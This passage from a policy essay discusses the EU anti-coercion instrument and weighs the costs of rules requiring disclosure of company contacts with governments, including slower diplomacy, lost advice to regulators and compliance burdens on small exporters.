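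The anti-coercion instrument has a practical advantage over disclosure rules, because nobody has to prove that a company was behind the threat. The American offer of late 2025, to lower steel tariffs only if the EU eased its digital rules, plausibly meets its definition of coercion. The US Mission's letter about the Code doesn't appear to, since nobody has reported that it contained a threat.

The EU didn't use the instrument against the United States in 2025. Retaliation can deter a threat like the one in the heater example only if country A expects it, and it also hurts consumers and firms in country B. A finding of coercion needs a qualified majority in the Council, so as few as four governments can block it. A foreign government could therefore threaten exporters in those countries, who would ask their own governments to vote against a response.

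### The costs of these safeguards

Publishing every exchange between governments would make diplomacy slower and probably less honest. A regulator may find it easier to correct a mistake in private than to give way in public to a foreign ministry. Governments could publish each exchange after the rule is final, or after six months if it is still undecided. That would protect the negotiation, but opponents would learn of the company's role too late to answer it.

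Strict limits on contact would also deprive regulators of advice. Wider consultation can bring in people who disagree with the companies, but Wei and colleagues warn that it can slow policy down, which is a serious drawback when AI develops so quickly.

The paperwork would burden large companies least, although they cause the most concern. If recording contacts with governments cost each company 40,000 a year, one with sales of 10 billion would spend 0.0004 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with sales of 2 million would spend 2 per cent. Small exporters such as the Mexican avocado company might stop asking for help with foreign barriers. Exempting small companies would prevent this, but a large company could then ask a small partner to make the request. A better exemption would cover only small companies that pay for their own lobbying and disclose any large company that helped to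 prepare it.
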